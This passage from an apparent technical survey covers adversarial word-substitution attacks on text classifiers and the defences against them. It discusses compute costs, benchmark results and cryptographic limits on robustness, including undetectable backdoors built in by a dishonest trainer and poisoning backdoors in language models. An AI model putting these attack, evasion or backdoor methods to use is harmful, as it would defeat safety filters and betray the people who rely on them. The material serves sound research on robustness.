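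Adversarial training adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data, so that the classifier learns to label them correctly. Xu and colleagues used this against their single-word attack and report that the attack's success rate fell by 30.4% on one classifier and 21.2% on another. Because searching for altered texts is slow, many versions of adversarial training don't choose real replacement words and instead shift the word vectors in a direction that makes the classifier more likely to err. Either way, training prepares the classifier only for the generated attacks and similar ones, and nobody knows how many other texts would still fool it.

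### Obstructing the search

Most attacks choose a position, try replacements, compare the resulting scores and keep the best text. The other defences interfere with one of these steps or limit how often the attacker can repeat them.

Hiding a classifier's scores makes it harder for an attacker to compare word swaps. If changing "clever" to "crafty" in a film review lowers its score but leaves the label "favourable", an attacker who sees only the label can't tell that the swap helped. Label-only attacks instead start with random swaps, which often change an undefended classifier's label, but they then need more queries to undo the unnecessary swaps.

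Misleading gradients make it harder for an attacker to choose which word to replace and what to replace it with. An attacker who has the network's weights can use one gradient calculation to estimate the effect of all 1,075 single-word swaps in a 215-word review. If the gradient is zero or erratic, the attacker has to test the swaps one at a time. Attacks such as TextFooler never use gradients, so misleading gradients don't make them any harder.

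Random changes to the input make it harder for an attacker to tell whether a word swap lowered the classifier's score. Suppose they cause the score to vary by about 0.1 between runs, while a useful swap lowers it by 0.02. Averaging 100 runs per query reduces the variation to about 0.01, which makes the effect visible but increases a 265-query attack to 26,500 queries. But a noisy score also gives ordinary users unreliable labels. If the defender averages many runs to prevent this, the attacker also receives a score with most of the noise removed.

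A query limit only restricts how often an attacker can query the classifier. At 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 265 queries takes three days. The limit has less effect if the attacker has done most of the work elsewhere. For example, the single-word attack by Xu and colleagues uses a list of 50 words prepared in advance, so it needs few queries per text, but preparing the list requires access to the classifier's gradients.

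An attacker can also search on a different model and hope that the altered text fools the real classifier too. Wang and colleagues found that news items altered to fool one recurrent network reduced another's accuracy from 92.5% to between 67.5% and 73.0%. BERT's accuracy on the same items stayed above 92%, so a query limit may still help when the attacker has only a poor substitute for the real classifier.

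### False security in image classifiers

Research on images had already shown that a failed attack can make a defence look more secure than it is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obstructed gradients. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

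Athalye and colleagues then designed adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defence. These broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits on image changes set in each defence's paper. Accuracy under attack fell to zero for the main technique of four defences, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. The remaining two defences used adversarial training. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small images, consistent with its published claims.

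The paper lists five warning signs of obstructed gradients. One is that attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with access, which should be impossible if the better-informed attacker is searching well. Another is that random sampling finds images that fool the network where a gradient search finds none. Researchers came to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is not proof, because the signs don't cover every case. They are particularly concerned with defences that inject random noise.

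Text attacks show a similar sign even without a defence. In tests by Guo and colleagues, random swaps fooled BERT on more than twice as many IMDB reviews as TextFooler did when each was allowed 400 queries, even though TextFooler had access to the model's scores. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because random swaps may change far more words.

The problem has continued with newer models. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 tests in which Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on twelve recent defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced them had reported almost no successful attacks.

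### A common benchmark for text

Papers on text defences used to test them with different word lists and budgets, so their results were hard to compare. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested ten existing defences and one of their own under the same rules. An attacker could choose from at most 50 replacements for each word and change up to 30% of the words in an AG News item or 10% of those in an IMDB review. The query limit was 50 times the number of words in the text, or 10,400 for an IMDB review of average length. The defender did not know the attacker's word list.

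The table gives some of the results, all for BERT. Columns named after an attack show accuracy under that attack. BERT-Attack uses a language model to suggest replacements.

| Defence | AG News, unaltered | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextFooler's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 488 |
| Training on altered texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 837 |
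| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 605 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 1,026 |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 1,493 |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 1,702 |

FreeLB is adversarial training with small shifts of the word vectors, and FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own variant, allows larger shifts. RanMASK hides random words before each run, SAFER replaces words at random, and both combine the results of many runs.

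On AG News, FreeLB++ beats every other defence against TextFooler by at least 12 percentage points, but several of them do better against BERT-Attack. Allowing larger shifts raised accuracy under TextFooler by 20 points and lowered it slightly under BERT-Attack. Someone who tested only with TextFooler would have concluded that the change made BERT much more robust in general.

SAFER's 39.5% on IMDB is far above the 9.5% that Bouri and Saoud report for the same attack, although both papers give the same figures for undefended BERT. Either the two groups set up SAFER differently or one figure is a misprint.

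A further experiment separates the effect of hidden scores from the rest of the defence. SAFER can average the scores from its runs or count each run as one vote for a label. Accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting. Both versions used the same underlying classifier and random replacements, and both had 94.3% accuracy on unaltered text.

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to voting making the attacker's search harder. SAFER's runs nearly always agree, so the vote may stay at 100 to 0 even after a useful swap. TextFooler then abandons that word because the vote hasn't changed. The results for RanMASK support this explanation. When it hid 5% of the words, its runs mostly agreed, and voting raised accuracy under attack from 21.5% to 68.6%. When it hid 90%, the runs disagreed more, so the vote shares gave the attacker more information, and the gain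 was only ten points.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging when researchers want to show that a defence works. Voting may still give some real protection, since SAFER's certificates apply to votes. But the certificates cover only listed words. When Li and colleagues gave SAFER the attacker's word list, its accuracy with averaging rose from 31.8% to 46.6%.

Even with averaging, a failed attack may only mean that the search missed a text that fools the classifier. Li and colleagues' rules make this more likely because their limits suit fast greedy searches. The researchers left out genetic and particle swarm attacks, which did poorly under the query limit in preliminary tests. They say they set a limit because almost no model can stay accurate when an attacker may make very many queries.

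### Larger budgets and unfamiliar attacks

A newer test shows how much the budget can change the result. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied models that score texts instead of labelling them. These include retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which sort those passages more carefully; and reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during its training. An attack on a retriever succeeds if its edits make an irrelevant passage rank first.

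Researchers trained a retriever to resist simple edits such as misspellings and repeated words, then attacked it with two search budgets, one of up to 8,192 candidate texts per passage and the other of up to 131,072.

| Retriever | Success with smaller budget | Success with larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial training | 9.3% | 78.0% |

Most of the benefit of adversarial training in this case was a roughly sixteenfold increase in the search an attacker needs. Measured only with the smaller search budget, the training seems to stop seven out of every eight successful attacks. But with the larger budget, the attacker succeeds against the trained model about as often as against the ordinary model with the smaller budget. The training may have removed some fooling texts, but it left many that were harder to find.

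The protection also carried over poorly to other attacks. Training a reward model against word swaps chosen with gradients reduced the success rate of those swaps from 95.3% to 68.3%. Swaps suggested by a language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%, though the average number of edits rose from 49 to 76, counting each failure as the maximum of 512.

Training a reranker against simple edits did not protect it from attacks that insert an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage. The share of insertions that raised the passage's score went from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted sentences reduced it to 0.2%. Combining several kinds of training gave the broadest protection and had little effect on the models' ordinary performance, but no combination stopped every attack.

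These attacks can change the text's meaning or even turn it into nonsense, so they are not word-substitution attacks in the strict sense. Some may succeed because the edits really do change the subject. In one example, the search query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and after 128 swaps a passage about trees ends with a warning about coffee poisoning, so a higher score from the reranker is partly justified.

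### What a higher cost is worth

A defence that makes texts that fool the classifier harder to find can be useful even if it doesn't eliminate them. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare this with ordinary computer security, where engineers measure a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. They argue that raising the cost of attacks can protect a system as effectively as lowering their success rate, since real attackers have limited budgets and want a return on what they spend.

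Whether the extra cost deters an attacker depends on how much a successful text is worth to them. In 2022, Li and Yang estimated that finding a text that fools the classifier costs roughly $0.50 to $1 on a commercial service. A hundredfold increase in queries would raise that to between $50 and $100. That would be too much to spend on getting a single fake review past a filter, but negligible for a fraudster who can send the same phishing email to a million people. More queries also take more time and give the service more chances to detect thousands of nearly identical texts.

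An attacker with a copy of the classifier needs only computing power to query it. By the usual estimate, a transformer performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word piece it reads. BERT has about 110 million parameters, so TextFooler's 488 queries for an IMDB review take roughly 30 trillion operations. A processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second would finish in a third of a second, and a hundred times as many queries would take about half a minute.

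These defences also require more computation from the defender. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, SAFER ran BERT 100 times for each AG News item, including unaltered ones, while TextFooler's average number of queries rose only from 317 to 350. On IMDB, SAFER used 16 runs per review, and the attack needed about three and a half times as many queries as it did without the defence. A defender who wanted only to make attacks more expensive could have used less computation by limiting queries or charging more for them.

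Any estimate of how much searching an attacker must do is based on the best attack known at the time. A better search method could reduce that amount without any change to the classifier. Only a proof covering every possible search method could rule this out, and testing particular attacks cannot provide one.

### Plotting success against compute

A success rate alone doesn't show how much computation an attack needs. If an attack breaks one model on the first attempt and another on the tenth, its success rate after ten attempts is 100% against both. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore plot the share of successful attacks against the average number of arithmetic operations per attack. They use the curve to find how many operations are needed to reach a 50% success rate. If an attack doesn't reach 50% within the budget, they record this number as infinite, although a larger budget or a different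 attack might still reach it.

How much more compute an attacker needs against a larger model depends strongly on the attack. In tests of chatbots, moving from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion raised the compute needed for 50% success by a factor of about 20 for an attack guided by gradients, but only 2.8 for a low-compute attack that tries ready-made wordings. An attacker can choose the method that needs the least compute, so the figure that matters to a defender is the lowest among all known attacks.

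Most of the twentyfold increase also comes from the size of the model. Each step on a network 14 times as large takes about 14 times as many operations, so the number of steps rose by less than 50%. If the attacker sends queries to a hosted service, the service does most of that computing, so the price per query better measures the attacker's cost.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) report the most extensive measurements for classifiers in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained language models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters on tasks such as recognising spam and judging IMDB reviews. Their attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of a text instead of replacing words. The success rate rose smoothly with the attacker's compute for both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

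For spam, they also plotted the compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against the compute the defender used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a slope of 1 means that the attacker must double their compute whenever the defender does. Every model they studied had a slope below 1. With a slope of one half, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

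Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but training them on those examples took more compute. When defenders used the same amount of compute, attackers still needed more compute to attack the larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. They are extrapolating from models of at most about 12 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of late 2026. Without adversarial training, size did not guarantee robustness, and some larger models were easier to fool on the spam task than smaller ones.

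The slopes don't reflect how often each side has to repeat its computation. The defender trains the classifier once, while the attacks by Howe and colleagues started over on every text. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker has to try about fifty texts on average to fool the classifier once, so each success takes about fifty times the compute shown for a single text. The slopes therefore make the defender's position look worse than it is against an attacker who needs many different fooling texts, but not against one who can reuse the same text.

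## What cryptographic hardness can and cannot give a classifier

Encryption protects a message by making the search for its key too long to finish. The key still exists, just as texts that fool a classifier still exist when its defences only slow an attacker down. But each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys to try, so a cryptographer can make the search as long as necessary, while the text defences tested so far multiply the attacker's work by a small factor. Since 2018, theorists have studied whether a classifier could have the kind of protection that encryption provides. Some artificial classifiers can, but computational hardness can also work against the defender.

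### From a hard problem to a secure system

An NP-hardness proof shows that hard instances exist, but a cryptographer also needs a fast way to generate them, because every new key creates a new instance. Nearly all the generated instances must be hard. If one key in ten were easy to find, an eavesdropper could read a tenth of all messages. The recipient also needs a secret that makes the instance easy to solve, because without it the recipient couldn't read the message.

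An ordinary text classifier lacks the conditions that cryptography relies on. Its weights are trained for accuracy, not to create hard search problems. The attacker can usually choose which text to attack and abandon a difficult one. The defender has no secret that makes certification easier.

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's 1978 cryptosystem shows what can go wrong. It rests on subset sum, the problem that Lei and colleagues later used to prove word substitution NP-hard. Subset sum is easy if each number in the list is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, as in 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. To make 40, one takes 30, the largest number that fits, and then does the same with the remaining 10, which gives 7 and 3.

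The recipient disguises such a list before publishing it. In a small example, the recipient multiplies each number by 17 and keeps only the remainder after division by 61, which gives 34, 51, 58, 55, 22. A sender encrypts the bits 01101 by adding the second, third and fifth published numbers, and sends the total, 131. An eavesdropper must find which published numbers add up to 131, and taking the largest number that fits no longer works. The recipient multiplies 131 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and again keeps the remainder after division by 61. The result is 40, which splits into 3, 7 and 30 from the original list.

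In 1982, Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack. It uses a pattern that the disguise leaves in the published numbers. Because 18 × 34 is only 2 more than 10 × 61, 10/34 is close to 18/61, and 15/51 and 17/58 are close to it for the same reason. With a random list, there are rarely whole-number numerators that make the fractions agree so well. Shamir's attack searches for such fractions using only a few of the published numbers, which keeps the search fast. It then finds a multiplier and a divisor that turn the list back into an easy one. Two years later, Ernest Brickell broke a version that repeats the disguise many times.

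Subset sum is still NP-hard. Merkle and Hellman had a secret and a fast way to generate instances, but their method produced only disguised easy lists, and the NP-hardness proof doesn't show that those are hard. Instances that nobody designed can be just as easy to solve, as noisy sorting shows for the ordering problem.

### Inputs with independent parts

For some kinds of input, hardness can't protect any classifier that makes a noticeable number of mistakes. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved this for inputs whose n positions take their values independently, like a series of dice rolls. Suppose the classifier errs on a share μ of these inputs. A polynomial-time attacker can raise the error rate to any chosen ρ below 1 by changing, on average, at most

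(2/μ) × √(n × ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

positions. The attacker needs no access to the classifier's weights, only its labels, the true labels and a supply of random inputs.

The attacker works through the input from left to right. At each position, the attacker estimates the probability that the classifier will err by completing the rest of the input at random many times. If some value at this position would raise that probability by at least a small amount τ, the attacker uses that value. If the existing value would lower the probability by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with the best alternative. Otherwise the attacker leaves the position unchanged.

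The probability starts at μ and must be 0 or 1 once the input is complete. Each position left unchanged moves the probability by less than about τ, and these movements mostly cancel out, leaving a total of roughly τ√n. If τ is small enough, that total is too small to bring the probability from μ down to 0, so it nearly always ends at 1. Because the probability can't rise above 1, only a limited number of changes can each raise it by τ.

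For a 215-word review and a classifier with a 10% error rate, the formula allows 508 changes to reach an error rate of 90%, more than the number of words in the review. At these error rates, the formula allows fewer changes than the text has words only when the text is longer than about 1,200 words. The running time in the proof grows with n¹², which, taken at face value, means about 10³⁸ steps for the review, so an attack can run in polynomial time and still be useless in practice.

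*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) greatly reduced the number of changes the attack needs. Its attacker looks for values that multiply the probability of an error by a certain factor, instead of adding a fixed amount to it, and so can make use of very small probabilities. An inequality in the paper implies that an idealised attacker who knows all the probabilities exactly always succeeds, with an average of at most √(2n × ln(1/μ)) changes. For n = 215 positions, this bound is about 31 changes if the classifier's initial error rate μ is 10%, and 45 if it is 1%. A real attacker has to estimate the probabilities and needs somewhat more changes.

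They also proved that, against some classifiers, an attacker who sees only labels needs exponentially many queries if every query has to stay close to the original input. To be efficient against these classifiers, the attacker must also query heavily altered inputs. Label-only attacks on text do something similar when they start with random swaps.

### Whether text has independent parts

The theorem assumes that the words of a text are independent, but in a review "script" is much more likely after "a clever" than after "the river". The theorem also lets the attacker insert any word that can occur at a position, even if it changes the meaning. An error means that the classifier's label is wrong for the altered text, so the attacker would need someone to judge the true label of each random completion. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that a similar result holds when the attacker only has to change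 the classifier's prediction. This requires no judge, but the words must still be independent.

Their method extends to dependent sequences if everything after a changed position is resampled. This would fit an attacker who changes a word while a language model is writing a review, so that the model continues from the altered word, but not one who edits a finished review, because the later words stay as they were.

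If someone rewrites a review by picking a word at random from each substitution set, the choice at one position doesn't affect the others. If 1% of all such rewritings fool the classifier, the idealised attacker of Etesami and colleagues can start from most rewritings of a 215-word review and reach a fooling one with about 45 changes. This guarantee doesn't extend to the original review, which may be unusually far from any fooling rewriting. The running time also grows as the share of fooling rewritings shrinks, so the theorem gives no fast attack on the 3-SAT network, where perhaps one rewriting in 95 trillion flips the label. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the NP-hardness of attacking that network.

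The theorem fits text better when the attack comes during training, because the reviews in a training set can be roughly independent draws, while the words of a review depend on one another. In a poisoning attack, the attacker replaces some training examples so that the finished classifier misbehaves, for instance by mislabelling one chosen review. Suppose the classifier would mislabel that review by chance with one training set in ten. With 25,000 training reviews, the idealised attacker makes this happen by replacing about 340 of them on average, or 1.4%, and every replacement is a possible review with its correct label. To estimate the probabilities, though, a real attacker would have to retrain the classifier on a great many randomly completed training sets.

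### A classifier protected by signatures

Without independence, computational hardness can protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) showed this by adding a digital signature to every input. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

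The construction starts with any classifier that small changes can fool. In the new task, whoever generates an input x creates a fresh pair of keys, signs x with the secret key, and attaches the signature and the public key. The public key is written in an error-correcting code, which repeats information so that a reader can recover the key even if many of its bits are wrong. The new classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it passes x to the old classifier; otherwise, it rejects the input.

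An attacker who changes x needs a signature for the new version, and computing one without the secret key would mean breaking the signature scheme. Signing the altered x with a new pair of keys would require replacing the public key, which takes more changes than the budget allows. If the code tolerates 1,000 wrong bits and the signature has 400, a polynomial-time attacker with a budget of 1,000 bits succeeds hardly more often than the old classifier errs without an attack. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try all 2⁴⁰⁰ signatures, and so needs to change at most 400 bits plus the few that fool the old classifier.

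This defence depends on being able to reject an input. Garg and colleagues give a second construction for classifiers that must always choose a label. Inputs labelled 1 contain many copies of a valid signature, inputs labelled 0 contain none, and the classifier outputs 1 if it finds at least one valid copy. Turning a 1 into a 0 would require spoiling every copy, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed, and turning a 0 into a 1 would require forging a signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one and so fool the classifier on every input labelled 0, which is half of all inputs.

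Natural text has no such attachment. If an attacker changes "clever" to "crafty" in a film review, nothing else in the review proves that the word was changed. Requiring writers to sign their reviews would only protect a review from changes by someone else. The author of a phishing email can create a pair of keys and sign whatever wording gets past the filter. The construction avoids this problem by assuming that an honest source produces each input and that the attacker may change only a small part of it, but a spam filter has to handle text from dishonest sources.

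Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose unlimited attackers fool a classifier noticeably more often than polynomial-time attackers do, and that someone can efficiently generate inputs, train the classifier and check the size of a change. They can then train the classifier, draw a test input, and write the question "Does an allowed change fool the classifier here?" as a logical formula. Some of these formulas have solutions that efficient programs can't find. Combining many such formulas gives a way to generate formulas that nearly always have solutions, although efficient programs almost never find one. A defender who relies on hardness under these conditions is therefore also claiming that such formulas can be generated.

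A defence of this kind therefore requires average-case hardness, which an NP-hardness proof for the substitution problem doesn't establish. On short film-review sentences, a good heuristic succeeds nearly as often as exhaustive search, so there is also little sign of the computational gap the defence needs. Garg and colleagues leave open whether hardness could protect a classifier for a natural task.

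### When training is the hard problem

A classifier can also be vulnerable because its developer has no efficient way to find a robust one. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proved that, for a broad set of tasks, relatively few training examples contain enough information to identify a robust classifier if one exists. A shortage of data therefore doesn't explain vulnerability in these tasks, but finding the robust classifier may take exponential time.

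They then constructed a task in which a simple linear classifier quickly learns to label ordinary inputs. A robust classifier also exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn one if it uses only averages over the training data, not individual examples. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced this restriction with a standard cryptographic assumption. In its task, the robust classifier tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves. Akshay Degwekar, Preetum Nakkiran and Vinod Vaikuntanathan proved similar results from cryptographic assumptions in 2019.

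An invented task shows how a robust classifier can exist but be too hard to learn. The first word of each text is "good" or "bad" and matches the label. The next thousand words encrypt the same label, always under the same secret key, with enough repetition that it can be recovered even after a hundred words are changed. Training soon produces a classifier that relies on the first word, because that word is always right and the rest looks meaningless without the key. An attacker can then fool the classifier by changing the first word. A classifier with the key built in would resist this attack by using the encrypted label instead, but learning to decrypt it from examples would require breaking the encryption.

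In this kind of task, hardness helps the attacker. Garg and colleagues combined one such task with their cryptographic signatures. In the combined task, every classifier that an efficient program can learn is vulnerable to attackers with unlimited computing power, but one of these classifiers resists polynomial-time attackers.

Nobody has shown that classifying film reviews resembles these cryptographic tasks. People can judge altered reviews without a secret key, which suggests that a more robust classifier exists, but it doesn't show that finding one is as hard as breaking a cipher. The difficulty could come from current training methods, which someone may improve.

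### Weaknesses that only their maker can use

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues studied what a dishonest firm could do if hired to train a classifier. The firm can build in a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the classifier give the wrong label when the input meets a secret condition. If the condition is that the input contains a hidden, valid digital signature, ordinary inputs almost never meet it, so the classifier does well in every test. The firm holds the secret key, so it can alter an input slightly to include one. Someone who can only query the classifier would have to forge a signature, and seeing earlier inputs that triggered the backdoor wouldn't help.

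An expert who examined the program might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also found a way to hide a backdoor in certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The firm draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights.

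A failed attack is almost no evidence that a classifier with this kind of backdoor is robust. Inputs that fool it lie close to ordinary ones, but only the firm can find them. A correct certification method would not certify an input that the backdoor affects. But certification methods also give inconclusive results for many harmless inputs, so an inconclusive result wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

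Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that backdoors planted through training data can't have cryptographic protection. The argument covers attacks in which the secret trigger condition enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model learns to recognise triggers from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and get an equally good recogniser. If no efficient program can learn the condition from examples, the attacker's training can't either.

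Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the condition depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When learning the condition would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which may not be available until someone has used the backdoor. The argument also doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training, so, as Kaneko notes, it doesn't cover the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

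The result also uses "reconstruction" to mean only recognising triggers. Kaneko assumes an efficient test of whether the backdoor has fired on a given input, but a defender who has the model and this test can already recognise triggers by running the model. It is possible to recognise triggers without being able to make them, as with digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key but only the holder of the secret key can create. The result doesn't exclude a poisoned model whose triggers work like signatures, although a model seems unlikely to learn to check signatures from examples through ordinary training.

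### When one side has more computing power

Polynomial time is a crude limit because real attackers and defenders differ in how much they can compute. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) compares the two sides by the size of their programs, measured as circuits. The attacker may submit any input. The defender labels each input and may also flag it as suspicious.

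A transferable attack, in their sense, is a single program that generates inputs on which every defender below a certain size often errs, and which those defenders flag about as often as ordinary inputs. An adversarial defence is a published model with a flagging rule. Against every attacker below a certain size, either the model must stay mostly right or the rule must flag the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs.

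They prove that at least one of these exists for every classification task that sufficiently small programs can learn, provided the winning side has quadratically more computing power. If the winner can use programs of size around S, the loser's must be smaller than about √S. For example, if the winner has a trillion operations, the loser must have fewer than about a million.

The proof treats the contest as a game in which each side chooses a mixture of programs and picks one from it at random. By a classic theorem, such a game has a value, which determines which side wins. A nearly optimal mixture needs only about s programs of size s, ignoring logarithmic factors. A single program containing the whole mixture has size about s², which is why the winner needs a quadratic advantage.

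The guarantees are weak. With one choice of constants, the attack makes small defenders err on 21% of its inputs, while the rates at which they flag its inputs and ordinary ones differ by at most 2 percentage points. The corresponding defence guarantees only that either the model errs on at most 54% of an attacker's inputs or the flag rates differ by at least 0.1 percentage points. With two labels, random guessing would err on only 50%. Another choice of constants lowers the 54% to 25%, but then the defence also counts as successful if the flag rates differ by just 0.005 percentage points. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the attack or the defence succeeds for film reviews.

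Gluch and colleagues construct a task in which the attacker wins. Each ordinary input contains a public key, a bit, and an encryption of the same bit. The true label is the encrypted bit, which a defender can get by reading the unencrypted one. The attacker submits inputs in which the two bits are independent. A defender who can't break the encryption is wrong half the time on these inputs and can't tell them from ordinary ones.

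The same trick works for any classification task. One could attach an encrypted 0 to every film review and define the true label as reversed whenever the encrypted bit is 1. An attacker who encrypts a random bit would then defeat every defender who can't decrypt it. This attachment makes the task artificial, as the signatures did, but it helps the attacker.

The result resembles one by Degwekar and colleagues, who showed that if efficient programs fail to learn a robust classifier, that failure can be used to build a cryptographic tool. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether their own result also holds for tasks in which an input has many valid answers, such as text generation. They show only that the result can fail for such tasks when the advantage is slightly less than quadratic, by constructing an example that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence. In that example,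 a defender who does more computation after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every published model with the same training budget. Gluch and colleagues don't know whether a classification task can also lack both when the advantage is less than quadratic.

### Words instead of bits

Some of these theorems cover discrete word changes directly. The attack on independent positions allows any finite set of values at each position, including words, and the poisoning attack allows whole reviews. For signatures, a choice between two words, or even between the spellings "grey" and "gray", can represent a bit. Garg and colleagues restate the results about hard training to cover attackers who change a limited number of positions, and those positions could also hold words.

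However, a signature takes up a lot of room in a text. With five allowed words at each position, a 215-word review can hold about 499 bits. A compact modern signature has about 384 bits and would occupy 166 positions. At each of these, the word the signature requires has a four in five chance of differing from the original, so a dishonest firm would have to change about 133 words to trigger its backdoor. A 25% limit allows only 53 changes, so such a backdoor needs either much longer texts or an attacker who can insert new material. A fixed combination of twenty secret word choices would be easier to hide, and a random rewriting would contain it only once in 95 trillion times. But anyone who saw one text that triggers the backdoor could copy the combination.

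The backdoor hidden in random weights would need a new proof for text. It relies on moving an input's numbers slightly in a secret direction, but replacing a word moves its vector to one of a few fixed points, which may all lie in other directions. The theorem on unequal computing power covers text, because programs read all text as bits, but it assumes an attacker who can write anything. It would have to be proved again, with new definitions of attack and defence, for attackers who may only replace words in an existing review with synonyms.

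### One secret shuffle

Shuffling can also create cryptographic hardness. In *Permuted Puzzles and Cryptographic Hardness*, Boyle, Holmgren and Weiss (2019) construct pairs of distributions over strings. An observer who knows both distributions can easily tell which one a set of strings came from, but this becomes hard when the symbols of every string are rearranged in the same secret way. For one construction, they need only the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which also underlies some widely used encryption.

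Cryptographers choose the distributions so that shuffling hides the difference between them, whereas shuffled prose keeps many clues to its original order. The observer's task also differs, because identifying the source of a string doesn't require restoring it. To protect shuffled documents in this way, a publisher would need a proof that restoring the order is hard for nearly all documents of the kind being published, and no such proof exists for ordinary prose.
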